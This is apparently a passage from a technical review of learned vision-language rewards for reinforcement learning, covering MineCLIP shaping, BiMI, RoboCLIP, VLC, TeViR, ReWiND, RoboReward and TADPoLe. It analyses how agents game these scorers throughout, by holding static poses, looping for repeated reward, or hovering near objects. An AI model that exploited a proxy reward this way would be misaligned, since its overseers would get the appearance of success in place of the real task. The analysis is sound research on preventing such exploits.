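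The standard warning is a bicycle simulation in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles (recounted in Klassen's 2016 slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The equivalent reward for clip scores is $\max(P_t - P_{t-1}, 0)$, which gives 0.7 for every cycle of the loop above. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of this kind to rewards that don't come from a potential.

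Clipping decreases to zero is safe if the program also stores the best value so far. Fan and colleagues' hand-written reward for milking does this. It rewards the agent for getting closer to the cow than at any earlier point in the episode, so walking away and coming back adds no reward. For hunting, the program resets the record whenever the agent hits the cow, so the agent can be rewarded for chasing it again.

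One could treat a clip score in the same way and reward the agent only when the score reaches a new high. The total reward could then never exceed 1, and the agent could not collect more by repeating the same behavior in a loop. But a single false positive early in the episode would use up most of the reward. If a glimpse of the sky scored 0.9, the agent could get at most 0.1 more from the chicken.

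### What a 16-frame potential needs

Ng and colleagues define the potential on states of the environment, but $P_t$ depends on the last 16 frames. Two agents standing in the same place and facing the same cow can have different scores if one has been watching it for a second and the other has just turned to face it. The theorem still applies if the state includes those frames, as in the argument about loops. When the task reward depends only on the environment's state, as it does for milking a cow, the best policy doesn't need the extra frames.

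The learner might still need earlier frames, though. Fan and colleagues' agents received one frame at a time, together with their previous action, their position and some information about nearby blocks. To predict its future reward, an agent has to know how much of the score it has already been rewarded for, and one frame may not show this. The theorem concerns the best policy and doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it easily.

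Many algorithms keep an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates include the potential. A good potential therefore points the agent in the right direction early on. With a bad one, the chicken hunter would start with too high an estimate for looking at the sky, and unlearning it could take longer than the training lasts.

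When the clip score is the only source of reward, potential-based shaping gives every behaviour in an endless episode the same total, $-P_0$. Milking a cow, staring at it and walking away all get the same reward, so the agent has no goal. Shaping can therefore protect the success bonus in the animal tasks, but it can't serve as the only reward in the creative ones.

Even with a task reward, the benefits may be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method without a vision model, on a simulated running humanoid. Potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, but the results depended less on how the designer scaled them. That could be useful with a clip score, whose scale has no natural relation to the success bonus.

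### When a model predicts the difference

When the reward is the difference between two scores, the gains and losses around a loop always cancel, apart from discounting. This is not guaranteed if a model takes two images and predicts the change directly. Suppose it predicts 0.10 for moving a gripper forwards and −0.08 for moving it back. The agent then earns 0.02 each time it moves the gripper back and forth, even though neither error looks serious alone.

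Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, train a model of this type for robot arms. It receives images from several cameras before and after a movement, along with images of the start and the goal. They limit the problem by predicting relative progress. The model measures a forward movement as a share of the remaining distance and a backward movement as a share of the distance already covered. If the robot is halfway and the model predicts a forward step of 0.5, the estimated progress rises to 0.75. The estimate always stays between 0 and 1, so the robot could still inflate it by going back and forth, but never above 1.

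They also compare an estimate that starts from the initial state with one that works backwards from the goal. The two tend to agree in familiar scenes but often diverge in scenes unlike the training data, and when they diverge, the program mostly keeps its previous estimate. This targets false positives more directly than any of the three MineCLIP formulas, because it is designed to detect when the score is unreliable. It will miss cases where both estimates are wrong in the same way.

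Tan and colleagues convert the progress estimate into a reward by potential-based shaping. They warn that using dense rewards naively creates a "semantic trap", in which the agent collects high scores at intermediate steps instead of finishing the task. Given one human demonstration, their system raised a robot's success rate from nearly zero to 95% within about 150 attempts. The reward model, the cameras and the shaping all contribute to this figure, so it is weak evidence for the effect of shaping alone. *LaGEA* (2025) protects the task reward differently, by letting its vision-language signal fade as the agent improves.

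### Testing false positives against missed successes

All of these formulas take the scores as given. Huang and colleagues studied what happens when the scores are wrong, using three games with long tasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbs through rooms full of traps and collects keys. Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. In the Minigrid task, the agent must visit objects in a maze in the right order. In each game, the agent follows a list of written instructions, and a scorer rates its progress on the current one.

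To separate scoring errors from other problems, they first replaced the vision model with rewards computed from the game state in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to leave three rooms through a particular door. All agents in the table also received RND, a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The last column is higher for agents that learned faster.

| Instruction reward | Reached the exit | Learning speed |
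|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small rewards for merely getting near a target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Rewards for later instructions before earlier ones are done | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Ignoring the order of the instructions did the most damage. Agents went for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key. A clip scorer that covers only one second of video couldn't prevent this, because fetching the key and reaching the door happen much further apart than that. The program has to keep track of which instructions the agent has completed.

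Huang and colleagues treat the first row as a case in which the scorer misses every success, and conclude that false positives are worse. That holds only because RND gave the agent another reason to explore, and missed successes do little harm when something else can lead the agent to the goal. Without RND or any instruction reward, the agent never reached the exit, while correct instruction rewards alone raised its success rate to 100%.

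In a second comparison, they removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added a reward of 0.1 to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false rewards hurt more, although each was only a tenth the size of a correct one and the agent could collect it only once. But a game has far more irrelevant states than instructions. Removing 10% of 97 instruction rewards takes away about 10 points, while adding 0.1 to 10% of 10,000 states would make 100 points available. The result is what one would expect with a real scorer, which scores many more wrong moments than right ones, but it doesn't show that one false reward does more harm than one missing reward.

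### Is the cosine to blame?

With real vision models, Huang and colleagues found rewards throughout the map. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents even received them for falling off cliffs. They attribute many of these false positives to cosine similarity. Sentences that share most of their words, such as "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", can have similar embeddings even though they lead to different outcomes. A clip can also match an instruction with several parts when the agent has done only some of them or done them in the wrong order.

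They checked this by reversing clips, swapping the order of two joined clips, cutting out one part, and adding "do not" to instructions. The scores stayed high. An agent can leave out a step or do things backwards, but it can't change its instructions, so the negated instructions matter less here.

These tests don't show that the cosine is at fault, though. If the encoder gives a clip and its reversal the same embedding, a dot product can't separate them either. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the cosine with another measure on the same embeddings, and their remedy still uses the cosine.

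### Which of the scorers read clips

Huang and colleagues tested one frame scorer and one clip scorer. The frame scorer, Pixl2R, uses CLIP to compare only the latest frame with the instruction. The clip scorer, a variant of an earlier system called ELLM, reads a short stretch of the agent's trajectory. It uses either CLIP with an added recurrent network, which processes the frames in order, or X-CLIP, a model already trained on videos with text. The researchers fine-tuned all of these models on recordings of expert play.

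The table gives precision on test recordings, meaning the percentage of clips or frames accepted by the scorer that really matched the instruction.

| Scorer | Input | Crafter | Minigrid | Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R with CLIP | One frame | 98 | 70 | 83 |
| ELLM variant with CLIP | Several frames | 98 | 73 | 88 |
| ELLM variant with X-CLIP | Several frames | 21 | 17 | 80 |

Adding frames to CLIP helped a little. The model with video pre-training did far worse in two of the games, where about four in five of the clips it accepted should have been rejected. The games' simple graphics may explain part of this, but CLIP was tested on the same graphics.

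In Crafter, agents trained with either type of scorer did worse than agents with no instruction reward, even though the CLIP versions had 98% precision on recordings.

### Paying once for each instruction

The original conversion formula made these errors easy to exploit. The program gave the agent the similarity score as its reward at every step until the total for an instruction reached 2.0, then moved on to the next instruction. An agent that stood still in front of a view scoring 0.25 would complete an instruction in eight steps. The cap limits the reward from one static exploit, but the program also counts the exploit as a success.

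Huang and colleagues propose a reward called BiMI, for "binary mutual information". The binary part gives a reward of 1 the first time the score passes a high threshold $\hat q$, then moves on, so holding a pose after that adds no reward. RoboCLIP also gives its reward only once, but at the end of the whole episode.

One approach is to set the threshold so that about 90% of recordings in which the agent follows the instruction pass. *VLAW* instead uses a fixed threshold of 0.8, which it checks against human labels for 40 trajectories. The 90% rule limits how many successes the scorer rejects, but not how many failures it accepts. In Minigrid, X-CLIP recognised 97% of the correct clips under this rule, but only 17% of the clips it accepted were correct.

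The mutual information part reduces the reward for instructions that the scorer accepts suspiciously often. After each round of training, the program counts how often the score passed the threshold for each instruction. It divides by the total over all instructions to get a share $p(l_k)$ for instruction $l_k$. With $p(l_k \mid \tau)$ for the similarity between that instruction and the recent trajectory $\tau$, the reward is

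$$r = \max\left(\mathbf{1}\{p(l_k \mid \tau) \ge \hat q\} - p(l_k),\; 0\right)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{\ldots\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If "climb the ladder" accounts for 40% of all acceptances, completing it gives a reward of 0.6, while completing an instruction with a 5% share gives 0.95.

This formula only works with a list of instructions. With a single prompt such as "milk a cow", the share is always 1 once the scorer has accepted anything, and the reward is always 0. The formula also treats an instruction that the scorer accepts too easily the same as one that the agent often follows.

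### How far BiMI helped

The next table gives Huang and colleagues' scores, which combine the success rates on the subtasks. DEIR is another novelty reward. The scales differ between games, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R (one frame) | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
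| Pixl2R, binary part only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM variant (several frames) | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM variant, binary part only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM variant, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM variant, BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In Minigrid, BiMI tripled the agents' score with the frame scorer and raised it by about 70% with the clip scorer. These gains look smaller next to the first two rows. Agents trained with both BiMI and DEIR did only slightly better than with DEIR alone, so most of the combined score probably comes from DEIR's novelty reward. The strongest evidence for BiMI comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the two rewards together clearly beat either one alone.

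Results in Crafter were poor throughout. Agents there have to eat and drink repeatedly to survive, and the mutual information part reduces the reward for repeating those actions. But every version with instructions also did worse than no extra reward. Huang and colleagues say that the fixed list of instructions got in the way, for example because it didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. A better scorer wouldn't have fixed the instruction list.

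Reading several frames has a small effect compared with changing the conversion formula. In Minigrid, switching from the frame scorer to the clip scorer raised the score from 12.4 to 19.4, with a spread of about 10 on the clip scorer's result. Keeping the frame scorer and changing only the formula raised the score to 37.5. When both scorers used BiMI, the frame scorer was slightly ahead in Minigrid and Montezuma's Revenge, and the clip scorer was ahead in Crafter.

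## RoboCLIP and robot manipulation

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed RoboCLIP to replace hand-written rewards for robot arms with one sentence or one demonstration video. The method scores a video of the whole episode and gives the agent a single reward at the end.

### One score per episode

RoboCLIP saves a camera frame at each of 128 steps, then keeps about every fourth one, because its scorer was trained on 32-frame clips. The scorer, S3D, is a video encoder whose filters span neighbouring frames, so it can respond to movement. It was trained on HowTo100M, a collection of short clips of people doing everyday things, paired with text descriptions. These clips contain no robot manipulation.

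S3D maps the 32 frames to an embedding $z^v$. The task's embedding $z^d$ comes either from a sentence or from a demonstration video, which goes through the same video encoder. With $T$ for the last step, the reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T \\ z^d \cdot z^v & t = T \end{cases}$$

Only the scorer uses the camera. The policy acts on positions from the simulator.

Suppose a still view scores 0.8. Under a level reward, an agent that reaches this view after 28 steps and holds it for the remaining 100 collects 80 for holding it. RoboCLIP scores the whole video once, so waiting adds nothing. Repetition by itself adds nothing either, because an arm that keeps opening and closing a drawer still gets only one score.

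Rewarding the robot only at the end of an episode does not correct the scorer's mistakes, so a video of a gripper resting on a drawer handle may still score higher than one of the drawer opening. Gumbsch and colleagues also rewarded their robots only at the end of each episode. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, their unmodified success detector often gave false positives, and the policy trained with it was much weaker than one trained on the true reward.

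The long window could help more than the delayed reward. MineCLIP's 16 frames covered less than a second of play, whereas S3D's input here includes the start and end of the episode. An encoder that uses frame order could therefore tell a drawer that ends up open from one that ends up closed. However, the learner gets only one reward for 128 actions and has to work out which of them mattered.

### What the score can miss

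Keeping every fourth frame leaves gaps of three steps. An arm can't do much in that time, but it might briefly lose its grip or knock something, and the scorer would have only the frames before and after. This is a minor weakness at 128 steps, but it would get worse in longer episodes if the number of frames stayed at 32.

The plain dot product is a stranger choice because it equals the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both embeddings, and the agent can influence the length of $z^v$ through the video it makes. If $z^d$ has length 1, a video with a cosine of 0.8 and an embedding length of 5 scores 4, while a worse match with a cosine of 0.5 and an embedding length of 10 scores 5. Sontakke and colleagues don't report the embedding lengths, so it is hard to know whether any policy gained reward this way.

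S3D might also give a high score to an episode that shows the right object but the wrong outcome. As a check before training, the team collected ten videos with varying true rewards for each of several MetaWorld tasks and compared them with the description of every task. The correct description matched best. However, the main text calls the reported numbers correlations with the true reward, while the caption calls them similarities between videos and texts. If they are similarities, a scorer could pass the check just by recognising the object, since the tasks involve different objects.

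### Drawers, doors and kettles

The first experiments used three MetaWorld tasks, each described by one sentence: "robot closing green drawer", "robot closing black box" (for closing a door) and "robot pushing red button". The policies trained first on RoboCLIP's reward and then on the true reward. Before the second stage, they could already complete the tasks and earned more than twice the true reward of policies trained with GAIL and AIRL, two methods that learn a reward from demonstrations. Each baseline had one demonstration, given as exact simulator states instead of images.

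All three tasks mostly consist of moving the arm to an object and pushing it. An arm that has only learned to approach the object may complete them just by continuing to move after reaching it, so they are a fairly easy test for a scorer that can't distinguish approaching the object from finishing the task.

In the next three tasks, set in the simulated Franka Kitchen, the robot had to move a kettle, slide a cabinet open and open a hinged cabinet. S3D's embeddings matched these scenes poorly with text, so Sontakke and colleagues used one demonstration video per task, filmed in the same kitchen. The true reward depended on how close the object was to its goal, not on the arm's position. RoboCLIP's policies solved all three tasks, while the baselines mostly didn't touch the objects.

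Videos from elsewhere also worked, including an animated hand pushing a button and a person opening a fridge. In another experiment, the team took the embedding of a video in which a robot pushes a button, subtracted the embedding of "red button" and added that of "green drawer". The policy trained on the result closed the drawer better than one trained on the sentence alone. With a dot product, this edited reward splits into three separate scores:

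$$z^{\text{edited}} \cdot z^v = z^{\text{push video}} \cdot z^v \;-\; z^{\text{red button}} \cdot z^v \;+\; z^{\text{green drawer}} \cdot z^v$$

An agent could raise the first score by pushing at anything and the last by making the drawer prominent in the picture. None of the three scores requires the agent to push the drawer. It probably did so because the scene had little else to push.

### The last-frame test

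Sontakke and colleagues also tested a reward based on a single frame. At the end of each episode, CLIP scored the similarity between the last image and a sentence describing the task, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent performed very poorly, and they concluded that CLIP gave no useful training signal. They suggest that a still image shows which objects are present but not the dynamics of the movement or whether the task is complete.

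RoboCLIP's comparison of CLIP with S3D is the paper's most direct comparison of frames and clips, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using one frame instead of 32. CLIP is also a different model trained on different data, and it had to match a sentence, whereas the S3D policies shown beside it had a demonstration video. If the CLIP run took place in the kitchen, where S3D matched text poorly, S3D might also have failed with a sentence.

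The claim about completion is also hard to accept for these tasks, because the last frame shows whether the drawer is closed or the kettle has moved. Scoring the movement might still help an agent that has never succeeded, because two failed attempts can end in similar images even though the arm moved towards the handle in one and away from it in the other. A clip scorer could give the better attempt a higher reward. If so, the extra frames helped the agent explore, which is different from preventing exploits.

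The paper doesn't give the CLIP scores that the agents reached, so we can't tell whether they found an exploit or learned nothing. A cleaner test would keep S3D and the demonstration video but replace the episode's 32 frames with copies of the last one. Another run with shuffled frames would show how much the order of the frames matters.

### A copied twirl of the wrist

Policies trained on a demonstration video copied more of it than the task required. In the sliding cabinet demonstration, the arm moved in a wide circular arc. The learned policy made a similar sweep, missed the cabinet on the first try, then adjusted and reached the handle. The hinged cabinet demonstration included a twirl of the wrist. The policy copied the twirl, missed the handle and opened the cabinet by pushing near the hinge.

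Neither is an exploit in the sense used here, because the true reward measures whether the cabinet opened, and it did. A designer who cares how the robot treats the furniture might call them exploits, but would then need a different true reward.

The twirl still suggests how a motion exploit could arise. A single demonstration doesn't give the scorer enough information to identify which parts matter. A moving arm also takes up more of the picture than a small change in a door's position. A policy that twirled the robot's wrist in front of a closed cabinet might therefore score fairly high. Sontakke and colleagues don't report the score of such a video, though the test would be easy to run.

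The copied style is also better evidence than the last-frame test that S3D responds to movement, because a policy could hardly learn to reproduce an arc from one final image. But it doesn't show that S3D uses the order of the frames, since an arc played backwards passes through the same positions.

RoboCLIP worked better with one demonstration than with two or four. The paper's explanation is that the average of several video embeddings need not match any successful episode. As with averaged frames, the reward is then the mean of the scores for each demonstration, so the highest-scoring movement may be a compromise between them.

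On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee mug or turning a tap, policies trained on text or on videos from elsewhere sometimes approached the object but didn't finish. This resembles the static exploit in which a gripper rests on a handle, but to confirm that, we'd need to know whether these episodes scored about as high as successful ones. After fine-tuning on one demonstration that included the robot's actions, the policies completed the tasks, which shows that the arm could do them but hadn't learned to from RoboCLIP's reward.

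### Which checkpoint counts

Sontakke and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and then kept the model with the best true reward. This can hide an exploit that develops late in training, as in this invented example:

| Checkpoint | Learned score | True success |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 20% |
| Middle | 7 | 70% |
| Late | 9 | 15% |

Choosing a checkpoint by true success gives a result of 70%, while choosing by the learned score gives 15% and exposes the exploit, because the score kept rising as success fell. Rocamonde and colleagues used this stricter method for their humanoid. RoboCLIP lists its own method, choosing by true success, as a limitation, since outside a simulator a person would have to watch the robot to decide when to stop. This doesn't show that RoboCLIP's policies got worse late in training, but the reported results couldn't reveal it if they did.

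### Reruns by other teams

RoboCLIP has done poorly as a baseline in later work. *TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on RoboCLIP's reward, without any true reward, for eight MetaWorld tasks specified by sentences. The policies failed at almost all of them. In a window-closing task, the arm reached the window but didn't close it. As with the coffee mug, it is unclear whether this earned a high score. Unlike the policies in the original RoboCLIP experiments, these worked from images and used a different learning algorithm.

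Gumbsch and colleagues gave RoboCLIP demonstration videos for four MetaWorld tasks and found no meaningful success over ten runs. Their learner did much better with the true reward, so RoboCLIP's reward was probably the problem, at least on those tasks.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used RoboCLIP only to score fixed videos and trained no policy on those scores. Within successful demonstrations of 17 tasks, the correlation between score and elapsed time was 0.01. That test is slightly unfair, because RoboCLIP is meant to score whole episodes. But its scores also had a rank correlation of 0.00 with whether attempts were failed, nearly successful or successful, and a reward given at the end of an episode has to distinguish those outcomes.

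### Training a score to rise

In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a scorer on robot videos instead of using one trained on videos of people. Their model, VLC, takes 12 frames spread over the video so far. A copy of CLIP's image encoder encodes each frame, and a transformer then processes the encoded frames in order, together with the sentence describing the task, and outputs a score. Because VLC combines video and text before scoring, the score can depend on different visual details for different tasks.

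Part of the training is contrastive, as in MineCLIP. The team noticed that a model can solve much of this by matching the objects named in a caption to the objects in the video, regardless of whether the robot succeeds. They therefore added failed attempts as negatives, along with a second loss for successful videos:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{t} \max\big(S(v_{1:t}, c) - S(v_{1:t+1}, c),\; 0\big)$$

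Here $S(v_{1:t}, c)$ is the score of the first $t$ frames for the caption $c$. If the scores over a video are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the loss is 1 because the score drops once, from 3 to 2. The loss penalizes drops but doesn't by itself require the score to rise.

To check the design, the team recorded robots reaching for different objects from the same starting scene and counted how often the model scored the correct video above the others. Replacing separate embeddings compared by cosine similarity with the combined transformer raised accuracy from 60.0% to 80.0%, and adding the ranking loss raised it to 88.4%. There were only 19 test cases, so the gain from the ranking loss amounts to fewer than two cases.

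The team also trained policies on the score combined with a true success reward. The next table gives average success on six MetaWorld tasks that were not in the scorers' training data. The team fine-tuned every scorer on the same 40 other tasks. They measured success after the number of training steps needed to solve each task with MetaWorld's hand-written reward, so the numbers partly reflect how fast the policies learned.

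| Learned reward | What it reads | Success |
|---|---|---|
| VLC | 12 frames | 72 ± 11% |
| LOReL | First and latest frame | 59 ± 9% |
| RoboCLIP | 32 frames, at the end | 50 ± 12% |
| LIV | Images | 39 ± 11% |
| Voltron | Images | 29 ± 9% |
| R3M | Images | 16 ± 10% |
| None, success reward only | Nothing | 41 ± 8% |

LIV's average is uncertain, since its separate results for easy and hard tasks work out to about 52%, but VLC still outperforms all three image-based rewards. Every agent also received the success reward, yet agents trained with Voltron or R3M did worse than those with no learned reward. Voltron and R3M may have led agents to views that scored well but weren't useful, though the paper doesn't describe what the agents did.

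The number of frames can't explain the whole ranking. LOReL uses two frames and did at least as well as RoboCLIP, which uses 32. This version of LOReL is a classifier trained with reversed videos among its negatives, so it had to learn which of the two frames should come first. VLC's lead over LOReL is within the reported uncertainty.

Alakuijala and colleagues ran a separate test on recordings, in which each scorer had to pick the one successful attempt out of six. VLC was right 80% of the time, RoboCLIP 46% and LOReL 36%, compared with 17% for guessing. LOReL did worse than RoboCLIP on this test but better as a reward for policies.

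### TeViR and the imagined video

TeViR, a method from Chen and colleagues, uses a video generator before each episode to produce eight frames showing how the task should unfold, based on the first camera image and a sentence. At each step, the program compares the robot's current image with these frames. The comparison therefore uses one camera image at a time, and the information about order comes from the generated video.

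A counter tracks how far through this video the robot has got, and it moves up only when the current image resembles the latest frame the robot has reached. At each step, the robot receives a reward for similarity to the best-matching frame so far, plus 0.125 for every position that frame is further along. It also receives a bonus of 1 if the current image resembles the final frame closely enough, and a separate reward for exploring.

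The counter makes it harder to skip steps, such as pulling at a door without gripping the handle. But the final bonus doesn't depend on the counter and is added at every step. If the scene before a button press looks enough like the scene after it, an arm could in principle collect the bonus by hovering above the button without pressing it. Chen and colleagues use three camera angles, which should make this harder and reduce the depth errors of a single camera.

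The TeViR paper trained policies on this reward with and without a true success signal. Without that signal, TeViR did much better than RoboCLIP on eight MetaWorld tasks, but it was less stable than the version with the signal and stayed below 100% success on some tasks, including pressing a button and closing a window. The paper explains that policies settled on behaviour that only approximated the generated video. This could be a mild exploit, or the reward could just be an imperfect guide.

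TeViR depends heavily on the order and content of its generated frames. Replacing 12.5% of them with irrelevant or misplaced frames cut success at closing a window from 96.7% to 56.7%, and replacing 25% cut it to 33.3%. The test mixes the two kinds of error, so we can't say how much of the drop comes from order alone. The generator had also trained on 30 expert videos per task and camera, which makes TeViR less general than a scorer that needs only a sentence.

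### Rewinding successful videos

VLC's ranking loss never trains the model on a case where the score should fall. Zhang and colleagues address this in ReWiND by turning successful videos into failures. For example, they might stop a 100-frame video at frame 60 and then play the previous 20 frames backwards. If the robot had just picked up a cup, it now appears to drop it. The model must predict progress that rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. For a video that doesn't match the sentence, it must predict 0 throughout.

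This teaches the scorer that closing a drawer undoes the progress made by opening it. That should reduce the agent's incentive to open and close the drawer endlessly.

Another problem is that a model given the position of every frame can predict more progress for later frames without using the images. ReWiND therefore marks only the first frame. The table shows how this choice and rewinding affected rank correlations on fixed videos.

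| Version | Progress within successful videos | Ranking of failed, near-successful and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Marking every frame's position | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Marking every position improved the result on successful videos but made the ranking of attempts worse. A scorer that only counts frames would do perfectly on successful videos, since progress in them always rises with time, so tests on successful demonstrations can favour the wrong scorer. GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model to estimate how complete a task is in each frame, avoids this problem by shuffling the frames. Ignoring order can keep a scorer used this way from just counting frames.

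VLC ranked the same attempts slightly worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.18. For this test it had trained on five successful demonstrations per task, probably without the failure videos used in its original training, so the result doesn't show that its design is flawed.

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on ReWiND's score. On eight new MetaWorld tasks, average success reached 79%, about twice that of VLC. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while with VLC it rose from 8% to 10%. In both settings the agents also got a bonus for true success, which a person judged on the real robot.

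Rewinding a video of a success can only produce failures in which the robot appears to undo its progress. It can't show a gripper hovering beside the cup for a minute or pushing the cup off the table. Partly reversed videos also didn't stop robots from hovering near objects when the weakened SOLE-R1 supplied the reward.

### Cutting videos short and changing the instruction

*RoboReward* creates examples of failure in two other ways. It cuts a successful video before the task is complete, or it keeps the whole video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows only partial progress if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf. The model rates a whole episode from 1, for no success, to 5, for a perfect result.

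The changed instructions should make it harder to score well by bringing the right objects into view, because the same objects now appear in both good and bad examples. The shortened videos should help discourage stopping early. On fixed videos, the smaller model's average error was 0.845 points. It rose to 1.075 without the shortened videos and to 1.450 without either kind of altered example.

These gains call for some caution because much of the test set consists of examples altered in the same way. On real robot attempts, including natural failures, the errors were 0.806, 0.813 and 0.797, so training on altered examples made almost no difference there. This may be because the model had already trained on natural failures from the same kind of robot. The altered examples could matter more for robots without such data.

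The larger model also provided the only reward for training on a real robot arm, and that training started from a policy learned from demonstrations. The table shows success over 20 trials per task.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5% | 10% |
| Human judgment | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

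This is some of the better evidence that a clip scorer can train a robot without also rewarding true success. But training lasted only 6,000 steps, or about 86 full-length episodes, and started from a policy that already moved sensibly. This gave the robot less opportunity to find an exploit than if it had started from scratch and practised for millions of steps. The same model failed when Gumbsch and colleagues used it in MetaWorld, with different-looking images and a different learner.

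### What else the agents were rewarded for

All of these systems trained policies with learned scores, but several also added the true reward or used it to choose the result.

| System | Role of true success in training policies |
|---|---|
| RoboCLIP | Chose the checkpoint |
| VLC | Added to the learned reward, with a weight of 50 to 1 |
| TeViR | None in one version, added in the other |
| ReWiND | Added as a bonus, and ended the episode |
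| RoboReward | None on the real robot |

Alakuijala and colleagues chose the weight of 50 so that true success would override the learned score once the agent had found it. This is a sensible choice, and the agent still needs the learned score to reach its first success. But an agent trained this way has a strong reason to abandon a static exploit as soon as it discovers the real task. Its success rate therefore shows that the learned score is a good guide, but is much weaker evidence of what the agent would do if that score were its only reward.

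## Walking and running: image and video scorers on the same simulated bodies

A robot that holds the best-looking pose fails a walking task completely, so walking is a good test of whether scoring video clips instead of single frames removes this static exploit. Two projects have run image and video scorers on the same simulated bodies. TADPoLe takes its reward from image and video generation models, and MVR uses a contrastive video encoder and several cameras.

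### A reward from a picture generator

*Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, which introduced TADPoLe in July 2024, starts from a text-to-image diffusion model. Such a model generates pictures by predicting the noise in a noisy image and removing it. TADPoLe uses only the prediction and leaves the model's weights frozen. After each action, the program renders the new frame and adds random noise $\epsilon_0$ to it. The model then predicts this noise twice, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_y$) and once without it ($\epsilon_\varnothing$). The reward combines two terms:

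$$r^{\text{align}} = \|\epsilon_y - \epsilon_\varnothing\|^2, \qquad r^{\text{rec}} = \|\epsilon_\varnothing - \epsilon_0\|^2 - \|\epsilon_y - \epsilon_0\|^2$$

Suppose a two-pixel picture has true noise $(0.4, -0.2)$, and the predicted noise is $(0.1, 0)$ without the prompt and $(0.3, -0.1)$ with it. The first term is then 0.05 and the second is 0.11.

The first term measures how much the prompt changes the prediction, which isn't quite the same as how well the frame fits the prompt. The researchers expect a large change when the frame matches the prompt, because the model can then use the words to work out what the noise hides. The second term is positive if the prompt makes the prediction more accurate, which they treat as a sign that the frame looks natural. In their examples, the reward clearly separated matching from mismatched frames only at medium noise levels.

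TADPoLe scores one frame at a time. For walking, Video-TADPoLe instead uses a text-to-video model and adds noise to several neighbouring frames at once. With a window of four frames, each frame appears in four windows, once at the start, once at the end and twice in between. The reward for an action is the average over all four windows.

### The Humanoid and the Dog

For comparison, the team also built ViCLIP-RM, a contrastive scorer for video clips. It works like VLM-RM but replaces CLIP with ViCLIP, a video encoder fine-tuned from CLIP. It takes eight frames at a time, and the reward at every step is the cosine similarity between the video and prompt embeddings.

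All agents used the same learning algorithm and trained for 2 million steps on two bodies, Humanoid and Dog. The true reward comes from the simulator, which can measure things like speed. The table also shows whether most of 25 people recruited online thought a video of the trained agent matched the prompt, "a person walking" or "a dog walking".

| Source of reward | Humanoid, true reward | Humanoid accepted | Dog, true reward | Dog accepted |
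|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIV (one image) | 0.65 | No | 16.86 | No |
| Text2Reward (code, no images) | 3.35 | No | 63.15 | No |
| ViCLIP-RM (8 frames) | 25.51 ± 40.45 | Yes | 14.67 ± 9.84 | No |
| Video-TADPoLe | 145.60 ± 48.20 | Yes | 60.20 ± 8.82 | Yes |
| True reward | 275.06 ± 9.21 | Yes | 280.07 ± 3.07 | Yes |

With ViCLIP-RM, the Dog struck one pose and held it, even though the scorer read eight frames. This is what we would expect if a still dog matches "a dog walking" about as well as a moving one. But we can't be sure that this is a static exploit, because the paper doesn't give ViCLIP's score for the pose or for a dog that really walks.

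ViCLIP-RM's Humanoid took steps, but sideways and with a lopsided posture. Most raters still accepted it as a person walking. Scores averaged 25.51 but varied widely between runs. One run at about 100 and four below 10 would give roughly the same mean and spread, so the sideways steps may come from a lucky run rather than a typical one.

Video-TADPoLe did best among the visual rewards on both bodies, though it scored only about half as high as training on the true reward for the Humanoid and a fifth as high for the Dog. The researchers report that its Dog appears to take steps. Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward as code, scored slightly higher on the Dog, but the raters rejected the result, so a true reward of around 60 is a poor guide to what the Dog is doing.

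Two details make Video-TADPoLe's results more believable. The paper reports the last checkpoint of each run, so an exploit that took over late in training should show up in the results. The learned reward and the true reward also rose together during training.

### Was it the clips or the generator?

Video-TADPoLe differs from LIV in using several frames and a generative model. ViCLIP-RM helps separate these effects because it uses several frames but is contrastive, like LIV. Switching from LIV to ViCLIP-RM raised the Humanoid's reward from 0.65 to 25.51 and slightly lowered the Dog's. Switching from ViCLIP-RM to Video-TADPoLe raised the Humanoid's reward by 120 and the Dog's by 46, so most of the improvement came with the generative model.

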